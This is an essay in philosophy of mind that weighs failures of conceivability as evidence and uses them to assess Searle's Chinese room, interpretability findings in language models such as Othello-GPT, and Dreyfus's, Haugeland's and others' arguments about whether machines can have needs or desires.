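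Several people's failures to conceive of something can be stronger evidence than one person's. If ten people each have a hit rate of 0.2 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and they fail independently, their failures multiply the odds that the thing is possible by about 0.31. But people who share a training tend to fail together, so the failure of a hundred Cartesians to conceive of gravity acting across empty space was not much better evidence than the failure of one.

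The formula has a limitation that matters for AI. It counts any absence of success as failure, so it groups people who find a claim inconceivable with people who can't tell. Steffensen notes, following Yablo, that not finding something conceivable isn't the same as finding it inconceivable. Suppose, for the first row of the table, that people find a possible thing conceivable 20% of the time, find it inconceivable 10% of the time and can't tell 70% of the time, and that the figures for an impossible thing are 10%, 60% and 30%. With these invented numbers, finding the thing inconceivable divides the odds that it is possible by six, while being unable to tell more than doubles them. The formula combines the two responses and multiplies the odds by 0.89.

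A sceptic who says "I cannot see how a program could want anything" has good evidence that no program could only if they would probably have seen how, had it been possible. This may be true for a payroll program, since a patient person could read every line. It is much less likely for a learned model, which even its own engineers often can't follow. Nobody has measured how often people succeed at questions like this, and a sceptic might argue that they succeed more often than it seems. But the sceptic has to make that argument, because the failure alone doesn't show how likely they were to succeed.

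### The charge of poor imagination

The philosopher Daniel Dennett accused his colleagues of mistaking failures of imagination for insights into necessity. In terms of the formula, his charge is that their hit rate was low but they reasoned as if it were close to 1.

Dennett (1995) also made the opposite complaint in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*. A philosopher's zombie behaves exactly like a person but has no conscious experience. Many philosophers say they can conceive of one, and Dennett replied that they have underestimated the task. They imagine something that pulls its hand off a hot stove but never dreads being burned. But a zombie would by definition do everything we do, including complaining about pain and wondering why it has to hurt. Dennett compared these philosophers to someone who claims to imagine removing a person's health while leaving every bodily function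 as it was.

This second complaint is about false alarms. A high false-alarm rate also makes failures to conceive less informative, as the last row of the table shows, so Dennett's two complaints support each other. He can make both and still treat inconceivability as evidence in some cases. He argues that what philosophers imagine when they imagine zombies conflicts with their own definition of a zombie, and other people can check for this conflict.

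In *The Hornswoggle Problem*, the philosopher Patricia Churchland (1996) made a similar charge against those who think neuroscience will never explain consciousness. She argued that they reason from ignorance, moving from the premise that we do not understand something to the conclusion that nobody could ever explain it. In her view, adding "I cannot imagine how" contributes only a psychological fact about the speaker. She made the same point about Aristotle, who could not imagine how a complex organism could develop from a fertilised egg. Her own biology teacher could not imagine how living things could come from dead molecules, and concluded that chemistry would never explain life.

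Churchland also asked what it takes to imagine an explanation. Suppose someone says they can imagine how the brain coordinates movement but not how it produces consciousness. Asked how the brain coordinates movement, they will probably say that sensory neurons affect other neurons, which affect motor neurons. If that counts as imagining an explanation, then an equally rough account of how neurons produce consciousness should count too. The same question applies to people who say they can imagine how a program plays chess but not how it could want to win. Unless they know how the program chooses its moves, they may be using a stricter standard for wanting than for playing.

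People are also bad at judging in advance which problems are hard. Churchland pointed out that astronomers once expected more data to resolve a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but explaining it took Einstein's general relativity. The composition of the stars seemed impossible to learn because nobody could fetch a sample, until scientists discovered that each element leaves its own pattern in starlight.

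In places Churchland wrote as if nothing followed from a failure to imagine something. That is slightly too strong, since even a hit rate of 0.2 gives a little evidence. But she restricted the claim to subjects about which little is known, and allowed that the situation would be different if neuroscience had progressed as far as molecular biology. This fits the formula. As a science matures, people who know it become more likely to see how a possible thing could happen, so their failure to see how becomes stronger evidence that it is impossible.

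The charge of poor imagination doesn't apply to an argument that exhibits a contradiction, because anyone can check the contradiction, however limited their imagination. It also doesn't apply to Leibniz's argument from the definition of perception, Searle's from the nature of formal symbols, or LeCun and Zador's claim that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate. These may all be wrong, but showing that requires finding a false premise or a bad inference. The same is true of a forecast based on the past performance of machines, and of a failure to conceive of something when someone can show that such failures have usually meant the thing was impossible. Where the charge does succeed, it removes a reason for thinking something impossible but doesn't show that it is possible, because people can reason badly and still reach a true conclusion, as Churchland's teacher would have if vitalism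 had been true.

An argument may still depend on imagination for one of its premises. Suppose someone claims that symbols alone can't give a machine understanding. If their only reason is that they don't see how symbols could, their argument gives the claim no more support than their failure to imagine it does.

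## Understanding: the Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, gave the best-known argument that manipulating symbols isn't enough for a machine to understand anything. He focused on a program that Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. A program like Schank's could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never says so. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story. Searle called the view behind this conclusion "strong AI", which holds that running the right program is enough to give a computer a mind. He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind.

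### The man in the room

Searle proposed to test strong AI by imagining himself doing what the computer does. He knew no Chinese, and he imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He is then given a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those of the first, and a third, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes, so he can follow them without knowing what the symbols mean. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script (background knowledge about things like restaurants), the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he hands back answers.

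Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but there he understands what he reads. Searle thought it obvious that he would understand nothing of the Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it would understand nothing either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* condenses Searle's argument into two premises and a conclusion. If strong AI is true, there is a program that would make anything that runs it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese, so strong AI is false. According to the encyclopedia, Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment as late as 2001 because he considered a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker science fiction, but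 language models have since made such a program look ordinary.

Searle accepted that a machine can think. He regarded human beings as biological thinking machines, and allowed that someone might one day build a thinking machine out of silicon.

### Three premises

For readers of *Scientific American*, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set the argument out as a short proof:

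1. Computer programs are formal. Syntax, meaning rules for handling symbols by their shape, defines them completely.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics. Thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics.
4. So running a program is not by itself sufficient for having a mind.

The premise that programs are formal is a fair definition, and it fits language models even though nobody writes their rules. Running one means multiplying and adding numbers in a prescribed order, which a sufficiently patient person could do with pencil and paper. Paul and Patricia Churchland argued in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), a reply in the same issue, that neural networks escape the argument because handling symbols by rules is not their basic way of working. Searle correctly answered that any computation a network does in parallel can also be done one step at a time.

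Searle's premise that minds have contents is an observation. When someone thinks about the last election, their thought is about the election, and few people would deny that. Dennett denied that contents are intrinsic to anything. He held that we attribute beliefs to people, animals and machines because it helps us predict what they will do. But Searle's premise could be true in some sense even if Dennett was right.

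Searle's argument depends mainly on the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, which he supported in three different ways within one article. He wrote that the Chinese room had demonstrated it, that "at one level" it was true by definition, and that it was a logical truth, which anyone can recognise because trying to imagine the opposite leads to inconsistencies.

If Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics is only a definition, it is too weak for his purpose. Syntax could be sufficient for semantics even if we define them as different things. For example, a list of a field's sides and angles determines its area, even if the area isn't on the list. Defining the two words doesn't settle whether a sufficiently complicated pattern of symbol handling determines a meaning.

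Searle did try to show the inconsistency. Suppose, he wrote, that the symbols in the room do carry Chinese thoughts. The man gets bored and decides to treat them as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking through the window decides that they are predictions about the stock market. Searle asked which meaning the system would then have. He thought people could interpret the symbols in unlimited ways, so the symbols could have no meaning of their own. *Large Language Models Understanding* (Nissani, 2025) makes a similar argument, that an "ambiguity barrier" prevents language models from connecting their words to definite concepts.

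This is a real argument, but it identifies a missing explanation rather than an inconsistency. Searle saw nothing that could make the symbols mean one thing and not another. Philosophers have proposed candidates, such as a symbol's causal connections to the things it stands for, or its connections to other symbols in the same system. On a causal view, it doesn't matter much that people can interpret the symbols as they like. A photograph of Alan Turing is still of Turing when somebody mistakes him for another man. The woman at the window could also read the firing of Searle's neurons as chess moves, and his thoughts would still be about the election. Searle would have said that the biology of the brain gives his thoughts their content. He may have been right, but then a claim about biology rules out the computer, and the freedom to reinterpret its symbols adds nothing to the argument.

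That leaves the room itself as support for the premise, and most of Searle's critics have concentrated on it.

### The systems, robot and brain-simulator replies

According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does, and he is only one part of it, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the baskets of symbols. Searle answered by having the man memorise everything and do the calculations in his head, so that he no longer needs the room. Searle argued that the man would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

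The trouble with this answer is that something can be true of part of a person without being true of the person. Jack Copeland, a critic discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of brain modules that solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls. Most people who catch cricket balls can't solve a tensor equation. David Cole, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, has argued that any understanding in the room would belong to someone other than Searle. If Searle were asked in Chinese how tall he is or what he had for breakfast, the answers he handed out would have nothing to do with his own height or breakfast. The program would supply those answers and any beliefs and memories they expressed.

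Searle had a better reply to the systems reply than having the man memorise the rule book. He said the only reason to think a second mind is present is that the system's answers could pass for a native speaker's, and whether such answers prove understanding is the point in dispute. He added that a stomach also processes information at some level of description, and nobody thinks it understands anything. So the systems reply gives no independent reason to believe that the system understands. But Searle's case that it doesn't is no stronger. The man could find only his own understanding, so his failure to find any isn't good evidence that the system has none.

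Searle came close to resting his answer to the systems reply on what he could imagine. He was embarrassed to answer it at all, and found it hard to imagine how anyone not "in the grip of an ideology" could think it plausible that a man and some bits of paper understood Chinese together. In a later exchange in the New York Review of Books, Dennett quoted a letter from Searle making the same complaint, that bits of paper add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett replied that nobody had said they did, and that the claim was about the whole system.

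Defenders of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing. They propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera and motorised limbs, so that its symbols are connected to the things they stand for. This appeals to a common intuition that learning a language requires connecting at least some words with things outside language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Stevan Harnad's version of the problem, in which someone cannot learn what Chinese words mean from a dictionary that explains them only in other Chinese words.

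Searle first answered that the robot reply concedes his point, because it adds causal relations with the world to the program. That is correct, but a defender of AI can accept it, since engineers can add cameras. Searle then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still only follows rules. This argument again relies on the ignorance of the man inside. If causal connections give symbols their meaning, they do so whether or not he knows about them, just as a fuel gauge indicates the level in the tank without any of its parts knowing about petrol.

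In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies, neuron by neuron, everything that happens in the brain of a Chinese speaker who understands a story. How could the speaker understand and the program not? Searle responded by imagining water pipes in place of the simulated neurons, with each connection standing for a synapse. The man looks up which valves to open, and the right Chinese answer comes out. Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together would understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copied only the formal pattern of the neurons' firing, not their power to cause mental states.

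Searle argued that we have no more reason to expect a computer simulation of thinking to think than to expect a simulation of digestion to digest pizza. Many people find this comparison persuasive. But a simulation of a calculation does calculate, and Searle himself allowed that his desk adding machine had calculating capacities, though it understood nothing. The comparison supports his argument only if understanding is more like digestion than like addition, which is what he and his opponents disagreed about.

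In 1990 Searle also imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who act as the nodes and connections of a neural network. No one in it speaks Chinese. Churchland and Churchland pointed out that no neuron understands English either. They estimated that a gym that matched a human brain, with about 10¹¹ neurons and some 10³ connections each, would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths. They thought that if someone did assemble it, the natural assumption would be that it could think. Both sides report intuitions about a machine that nobody can picture in detail.

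### The luminous room

The Churchlands did not think that Searle's original room understood Chinese. They also expected the rule-based AI of the time to fail, judging by its performance. Their complaint was that Searle couldn't claim to know that syntax is insufficient for semantics, since this was exactly what strong AI denied. To show how easily such a premise can mislead, they constructed a parallel argument:

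1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are not sufficient for luminance.
4. So electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light.

Suppose a critic had used this argument against James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. To support the premise about forces, the critic describes a man in a dark room pumping a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays pitch-black. The critic says it is inconceivable that anyone could make light just by moving forces around.

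The critic is wrong, because light does consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet produces them too, but the man moves it about 10¹⁵ times too slowly, so the waves are far too long and too weak for a human eye to see. The room would look dark whether Maxwell was right or wrong, so the darkness is no evidence against him. The Churchlands also noted that the philosopher George Berkeley found it unintelligible that waves in the air could by themselves be sound, and that Blake and Goethe found it inconceivable that small particles could by themselves be light.

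Searle replied that the analogy fails because Maxwell's theory explains light by physical causes, while symbols as such have no physical powers except to bring about the next step of the program when the machine is running. He argued that syntax, understood as something abstract, can't cause anything, so it is nothing like electromagnetism. The hardware that runs the program does have causal powers, but strong AI holds that the hardware doesn't matter.

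The abstract half of the dilemma is correct, since a program lying on a shelf does nothing, as Dennett agreed. But strong AI is a claim about running programs. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied the reasoning by applying it to cakes: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be sufficient for making a cake.

The other half of the dilemma overlooks causal powers that depend on how a thing is organised and hardly at all on what it is made of. A lever can be made of steel or oak, provided it is stiff enough, and either will lift a weight that a person couldn't lift unaided. The lever's power is physical, even though we can describe it without mentioning the material. A running program organises a machine in a similar way, by determining which physical state follows which. Searle concedes that symbols can cause the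 next step, which already gives the running program causal powers of this kind. Whether enough such steps, suitably arranged, amount to understanding is still an open question, and the dilemma doesn't settle it.

But the luminous room shows only that a premise can look as obvious as Searle's and be wrong, not that his is false. Maxwell could also calculate the speed of his waves from electrical measurements and find that it matched the speed of light. Strong AI has never had comparable evidence, because nobody can calculate from a program's structure what, if anything, its symbols mean. Someone who has no theory of meaning that settles the matter can't determine by imagination whether Searle's premise is true.

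### What researchers have found inside language models

In 2025 and 2026, philosophers and computer scientists were still arguing about whether language models understand anything, and *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the field as "deeply divided". They also had a new kind of evidence, because researchers could now examine and change the internal workings of a trained network, while the man in Searle's room could report only on himself.

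The most closely studied example is a small network called Othello-GPT. In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so you can't directly tell from a list of past moves who owns which square. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the network, which has about 25 million parameters (adjustable numbers), to predict the next move from such lists, using 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that the network still predicted legal moves when the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with a certain opening, a quarter of all possible games.

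Li and colleagues then tested whether the network kept track of the board. They trained much smaller models, called probes, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the network's internal activity. The best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. But these probes could do some computation of their own, so they might have been working out the board state rather than reading it from the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues addressed this doubt with simpler probes that can only detect a direction in the network's activity. These probes failed when trained to label discs as black or white, but were nearly perfect when trained to label them as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was.

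Both teams also changed the network's record of a disc on its internal board, and the network then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is better evidence than the probes alone because it shows that the network uses the information. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the work on seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and reported more direct evidence that they learn the board.

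In a full-sized model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a pattern of activity that appeared when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. It appeared for text in several languages and for pictures, and reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When asked about its physical form, the model usually replied that it had none. When the researchers held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take such findings as evidence of a modest kind of understanding, in which a system connects many descriptions of a thing under one internal representation. They also describe two more demanding kinds: keeping track of the state of the world, as Othello-GPT does with the board, and grasping a principle that unifies many facts.

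Sceptics can point to cases where the internal picture is worse than it looked. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a test by Vafa and colleagues of another version of Othello-GPT, trained on real championship games. It would predict a move after one opening and reject the same move after another opening that led to the same position. When the testers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. A network can do almost perfectly on the usual tests and still have this fault, probably because it has memorised which sequences are common. The version trained on random games did not have this fault, but Cao and colleagues found that the probability it gave to illegal moves rose to 7.1% near the end of the game. Beckmann and Queloz also warn that Othello is a tiny, closed world, and that success there doesn't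 guarantee success in the real one.

A more radical sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that they have anything to do with meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a match between a model's internal states and some state of affairs does not show that the model represents it. Many theories of meaning also require a speaker to have acted in the world or taken part in a community, and predicting text involves neither. Othello-GPT is especially open to this objection because a computer generated its training games, so there was never a physical board for its internal board to be about. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that researchers have converged on calling something a "world model" if it is sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data, so a network can have a world model whether or not it understands anything.

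### Whether the findings answer Searle

Searle's thought experiment assumes impressive conversation, so impressive conversation can't refute it. He also meant his argument to cover findings about a model's internal workings. He wrote that whatever formal principles a programmer puts into a computer, a human being could follow them without understanding anything.

Suppose the man in the room has to run Othello-GPT. Each move takes roughly 25 million multiplications, so at one per second, without sleeping, he would need almost ten months per move. His stacks of paper would then contain a pattern that tracks the board, and altering the right numbers would change his next move. He would not know that the numbers had anything to do with a game. Searle would say that the researchers have discovered more syntax, and that the pattern is about a board only to them, because they read it that way.

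The findings refute the view, held by some sceptics, that these networks only tally which words tend to follow which. They also make it harder to accept Searle's statement that any intentionality computers appear to have is solely in the minds of their programmers and users. No programmer put the pattern that tracks the board into Othello-GPT, and it was guiding the network's moves before anyone knew it was there. Some interpretations of the pattern are also better than others. Someone who read it as a stock-market forecast could not use that reading to predict what happens when a researcher flips a disc. This weakens the claim that the pattern can be interpreted in any way at all, but it doesn't prove that the pattern has meaning of its own.

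Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* goes too far in the other direction when it argues that language models have refuted the Chinese room argument. A model places each word at a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, where "shoe" lies closer to "boot" than to "tree", and the essay counts this as semantics. But the learner with the Chinese dictionary could also build a map of how words relate to each other, and Searle would have called it syntax. The essay's stronger point is that newer models can recognise an apple through a phone camera. This is the robot reply, which depends on the theory that causal connections supply meaning.

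Whether a language model can be said to understand therefore depends on a theory of understanding, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that no definition of the word is generally accepted. Someone who thinks understanding consists in having and using the right internal structure will count Othello-GPT as a small case of it and can easily conceive of a larger one. People who accept Searle's premise will find it inconceivable that a mere program understands, whatever researchers discover inside it. Those who hold neither view have learned a good deal about how the models work but may still be unable to say whether the models understand.

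If Searle is right, a system could understand nothing and still use language as well as a person does in every situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that "real" understanding would then be undetectable and would make no difference to what the system did. Searle could accept that, since he was asking what a mind is. But his argument then sets no limit on what a program can do, including what it can plan or persuade people of. When he extended this argument to the dangers of superintelligence in 2014, he needed the further claim that a machine without real desires is no threat.

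## Wanting: bodies, needs and caring

Searle's argument sets no limit on what a program can do, but Dreyfus thought a machine without needs could never cope with everyday life, because it couldn't tell what mattered. He therefore wrote in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that the risk was not superintelligent computers but "subintelligent human beings" who had come to think of themselves as devices.

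Later sceptics define wanting by something other than bodily needs, such as caring what happens to oneself or keeping oneself alive. Their opponents define it by the behaviour it explains. Four cases help to compare these definitions: a thermostat, a chess engine, a person and a language-model agent (a language model connected to tools such as a web browser and given a task with many steps).

### Dreyfus's argument from needs

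AI researchers in the 1960s gave computers facts about the world and rules for using them. Dreyfus pointed out that the importance of a fact depends on the situation. A knife on a table matters in different ways at dinner, in an operating theatre and during a fight. A programmer can add a rule for recognising dinners, but that rule must treat some features of the scene as important. Their importance depends on a wider situation, which the computer needs another rule to recognise, and Dreyfus saw no end to this. He also didn't think anyone could list the important facts in advance. People who bet on a horse usually look at its age, jockey and past races, but one day it may matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner.

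Dreyfus argues that people avoid the regress because they are always already in a situation. Their tasks organise what they see, and those tasks serve goals that come from their needs as people with bodies who live in a society. A hungry person notices the bread without first listing everything in the kitchen and working out what is relevant.

Dreyfus argued that human needs don't work like a list of objectives and priorities that an engineer could give a computer. A program checks its objectives at intervals to measure progress, while a person's concerns affect what they notice at every moment. Herbert Simon and Walter Reitman had written programs in which an "emotion" could interrupt work on one problem and switch the machine to another. Dreyfus objected that emotions guide a person's thinking as well as interrupt it. He also argued that people tend to discover what they need only by finding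 it. A man who falls in love did not need this particular woman before he met her, but afterwards he does, and he comes to feel that he had lacked her all along.

In outline, the argument is this:

1. Acting intelligently in everyday life requires telling what matters in a situation.
2. The needs of a body living among others settle what matters to a person.
3. These needs are partly indefinite until something satisfies them, so no explicit list or set of rules can capture them.
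4. A digital computer has nothing but explicit rules and definite states.
5. So a digital computer cannot have needs like ours, and nothing is at stake for it.

Dreyfus's argument depends very little on what he could imagine, and if anything his opponents were the ones relying on imagination. The psychologist N. S. Sutherland had written that one could imagine complex systems that behaved intelligently without hunger, thirst, a sexual drive or any avoidance of pain. Dreyfus answered with an account of what those drives do for us.

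His conclusions are less consistent than his premises, though, because they shift between saying that something is impossible and saying that no one knows how to do it. In one place he claims that a computer could never simulate needs, because its "only mode of existence is a series of determinate states". In another he writes that "no one has any idea how to program needs into a machine". The final chapter combines the two claims when it describes the human way of being in a situation as "unprogrammable in principle using presently conceivable techniques". But if something is impossible in principle, the techniques people can conceive of now make no difference.

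Dreyfus's favourite comparison points to the weaker reading. He likened AI researchers to alchemists, who spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. But he added that people did eventually get gold from lead, once they stopped working at the level of alchemy and understood the atomic nucleus. He also allowed that "nondigital automata" might eventually do what digital computers could not.

The remaining argument, from determinate states, doesn't rule out a machine with needs, because something can be vague as a whole even when each of its parts is exact. A digital photograph can be blurred although every pixel has an exact colour. Similarly, a program might begin with a vague tendency to seek something and acquire a sharper one through experience, while every number in its memory stays exact throughout. This doesn't show that anyone has built a machine with needs.

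### From written rules to learned models

Dreyfus's regress is a problem for people who write rules. Nobody writes a rule about knives for a language model, which can learn from its training text how using a knife at dinner differs from using one in surgery. Dreyfus himself argued only against attempts to program a fully formed adult intelligence. He called the question of whether a computer could start out like a child and learn "beyond present psychological understanding and present computer techniques". He suspected that learning would require the same abilities, but he left the question open.

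Dreyfus's premise about needs also applies to learned models. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he wrote with his brother Stuart, traces two opposed visions of the computer back to the early 1950s. One was of a system that manipulates symbols standing for things in the world, and the other was of a network of simple connected units that imitates the brain. Dreyfus was much more sympathetic to the networks, since they could learn without explicit rules. But he thought people were much more holistic than neural nets, and he doubted that a network would generalise from examples as we do unless it shared our needs and had a body like ours.

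This doubt has a respectable basis in an argument by Satosi Watanabe, a pattern-recognition researcher whom Dreyfus discussed in 1972. Watanabe argued that every pair of objects shares the same number of properties. If we only count shared properties, which are endless, a plum is no more like another plum than like a lawnmower. We find the plums more alike because we treat some properties as more important, and a learner needs some such bias too. But Watanabe's argument doesn't establish where the bias has to come from, so it doesn't show that only a body could supply it.

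In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Dreyfus favored a model of the brain by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who had studied rabbits as they sniffed. In Freeman's model, a hungry rabbit searches until it finds something it needs, and the more this satisfies it, the more the connections between its neurons strengthen. When it next smells a carrot, its whole olfactory bulb settles into a pattern that reflects what carrots have meant to it in the past. Each significant new experience also slightly changes all the other patterns. Because the rabbit doesn't look up facts about carrots, it doesn't have to decide which facts to look up.

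Freeman had programmed this model on a digital computer, and Dreyfus didn't object. He explained that a computer can represent the brain's activity as a series of discrete events because the brain jumps between distinct overall patterns. That comes close to withdrawing what he had said 35 years earlier about determinate states. In a note he added that Freeman's model needed reinforcement learning, with the brain checking whether an expected reward was still on its way. Developers use related methods to train AI agents.

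Dreyfus argued that the remaining obstacle was the body. Programmers would need to give a machine a model of a body very much like ours, with our pains, pleasures, ways of moving and cultural background, before things could matter to it as they matter to us. He predicted that nobody would manage this, but his prediction was only about the human kind of significance. He accepted that carrots are significant to rabbits. So a creature can want things without a human body, and a machine might have needs quite unlike ours.

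Language models also give us reason to doubt that intelligent behaviour depends on needs. They can discuss knives and racehorses sensibly, and they mostly pick out the details that matter. Either something in them serves the function Dreyfus assigned to needs, or picking out those details doesn't require needs. His defenders can reply that the models learned what is relevant from text written by people with bodies. That is plausible, but it concedes that a system can identify what matters to people while nothing matters to it. Dreyfus might still be right that a program has nothing at stake, but we could no longer infer much from that about what the program can do.

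### Caring about oneself

The philosopher John Haugeland said more bluntly that computers don't give a damn. Lancaster University's lecture notes *The Prospects for AI* explain the point through shame, guilt and embarrassment. A computer has no sense of itself, so no experience can make it feel diminished. Some stories make sense only to someone who knows what that is like. For example, someone translating a story about an embarrassing episode into German has to see why it was embarrassing.

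Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, applies this to language models and treats giving a damn as a condition of understanding anything. On such a view, engineers could not build a system that understands and then add caring, because caring changes what understanding is. Haugeland later stressed responsibility, which he described in an interview by Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, as deciding between what one is told to do and what one ought to do. In science, it means giving up a theory when observations go against it.

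A thermostat and a chess engine fail this test. A language-model agent is a harder case. It may refuse an instruction on moral grounds or abandon a hypothesis when an experiment fails, as a responsible person would, but Haugeland would ask whether it would mind being wrong, and nobody knows how to test that. "Computers don't give a damn" is a claim about existing computers. To show that no computer could ever care, someone would have to explain what caring is and why no program could do it.

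It is also too strict as a definition of wanting. A rabbit wants a carrot without any thought of what it ought to do. A toddler who wants a biscuit has no theory to give up, and people who have stopped caring what happens to them can still want a cigarette.

### Organisms and wills

In an essay that calls AI "algorithmic mimicry", the biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that only living things have goals of their own, because they continually manufacture themselves. A bacterium takes in material, rebuilds its own parts and dies if it stops, so some things are good or bad for it whatever anyone else thinks. An algorithm doesn't manufacture itself, and somebody else supplies both its target and the computer it runs on. Jaeger adds that an organism meets problems that nobody has defined for it, whereas an algorithm works in a small world where people have defined everything beforehand.

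*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) cites Farnsworth's related objection that today's robots lack free will mainly because none is a "Kantian whole". The term goes back to Kant's account of organisms, in which the parts exist for the sake of the whole and also produce one another.

By Jaeger's standard, the person is an agent and the other three cases are not. This theory has a good deal of biology behind it and doesn't depend on anybody's failure to imagine something, but it is unclear how much Jaeger is claiming. Jaeger might only be proposing to reserve the word "agent" for things that make themselves. A chess engine would then not be an agent, but it would play just as well. Or Jaeger might be claiming that goals can only come from self-manufacture. That claim is much more interesting, but it needs a further argument, because explaining how organisms came to have goals does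 not show that nothing else could have them. Hunger strikers also pursue a goal that works against their own survival. Jaeger could reply that only a living thing could come to do that, which may be true of everything that has wanted anything so far.

He calls real agency in machines extremely unlikely within the current algorithmic approach to AI, but leaves room for other approaches.

In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make the stronger claim that an AI able to will a takeover of human society is impossible. They argue that human intelligence, including the will, is a capacity of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system. In their view, mathematics cannot describe such systems well enough for a computer to run the description, so no computer can have that capacity.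 In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they say that a language model only applies a "gigantically long equation" to its inputs, and that its makers chose the equation to fit samples of text.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that it is impossible for a machine to have a will, and again the argument doesn't rest on a failure of imagination. They may be right that mathematics can't accurately model complex systems such as the human nervous system. Weather is a standard example of a complex system, and nobody can predict next month's storms from equations. But their conclusion follows only if a machine has to contain an accurate model of a human nervous system in order to have a will. Aeroplanes fly without containing a model of a bird. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that engineers had a theory of lift to work from, and that nobody has a comparable theory of the will. That is correct, but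 the lack of a theory doesn't prove that a machine can't have a will. Training also produces abilities that nobody had a theory of. For example, Othello-GPT learned to keep track of its board without any engineer working out how it should.

### Desires as explanations

Dennett began with how we predict things. To take the intentional stance towards a system is to treat it as rational, work out what it should believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. Someone who assumes that a chess engine wants to win can predict at once that it will take an undefended queen, which they could not do by studying the currents in its chips. Dennett's definition, which List quotes, counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system, one that has beliefs and desires.

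List finds this too dependent on the person doing the predicting, and instead treats the success of the stance as evidence of agency. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't the ability itself. On this view, a desire is a representation of a target state, or a ranking of such states, and a belief is a representation of how things are.

To find out whether a desire really causes an action, List uses two conditions:

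- Without the desire, the system would not have acted.
- With the desire, it would also have acted in other, similar circumstances.

Taken literally, the definition gives a thermostat set to 20 degrees a minimal desire. If somebody had set it to 15, the heater would have stayed off, and at 20 it would also come on in other chilly rooms. But List also asks whether talk of goals explains anything that a lower-level description leaves out. For a thermostat it doesn't, because a description of the switch explains just as well why the heater came on. For a chess engine it does, because even a complete record of the engine's calculations wouldn't explain why it gave up a bishop.

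Critics often reply that the engine is just a mechanism. List answers that a person is also a mechanism at the level of neurons, yet it can still be true that they went to the polling station to vote. List's answer works against anyone who thinks a low-level description rules out desires, but whether a high-level description is true still has to be settled case by case.

Whether a language-model agent wants anything depends on whether it has a stable target. A model may give different users inconsistent answers, in which case nothing in it seems to function as a belief or a desire. List quotes Levinstein and Herrmann, who regard the question as largely empirical. It also matters which thing is supposed to have the desire, and List ascribes agency to the whole running system, not to the device underneath. For example, one model could run an agent that bargains for the buyer of a house and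 another that bargains for the seller. Each agent may argue for its own side throughout the negotiation, even though the model itself favours neither.

Levine describes another way to write down a goal, taken from theoretical neuroscience. The agent has a probability distribution g over the observations it would like to receive, and it prefers plans that lead to observations with a low average value of −log g. If g is 0.99 for feeling warm and 0.01 for feeling cold, −log g is about 0.01 for warm and 4.6 for cold, so a cold agent puts on a coat. The full formula also rewards the agent for learning about its surroundings. Dreyfus had written that nobody had any idea how to program needs. This at least is a program for a need, although he would have objected that somebody has to fix the numbers before the agent finds out what satisfies it.

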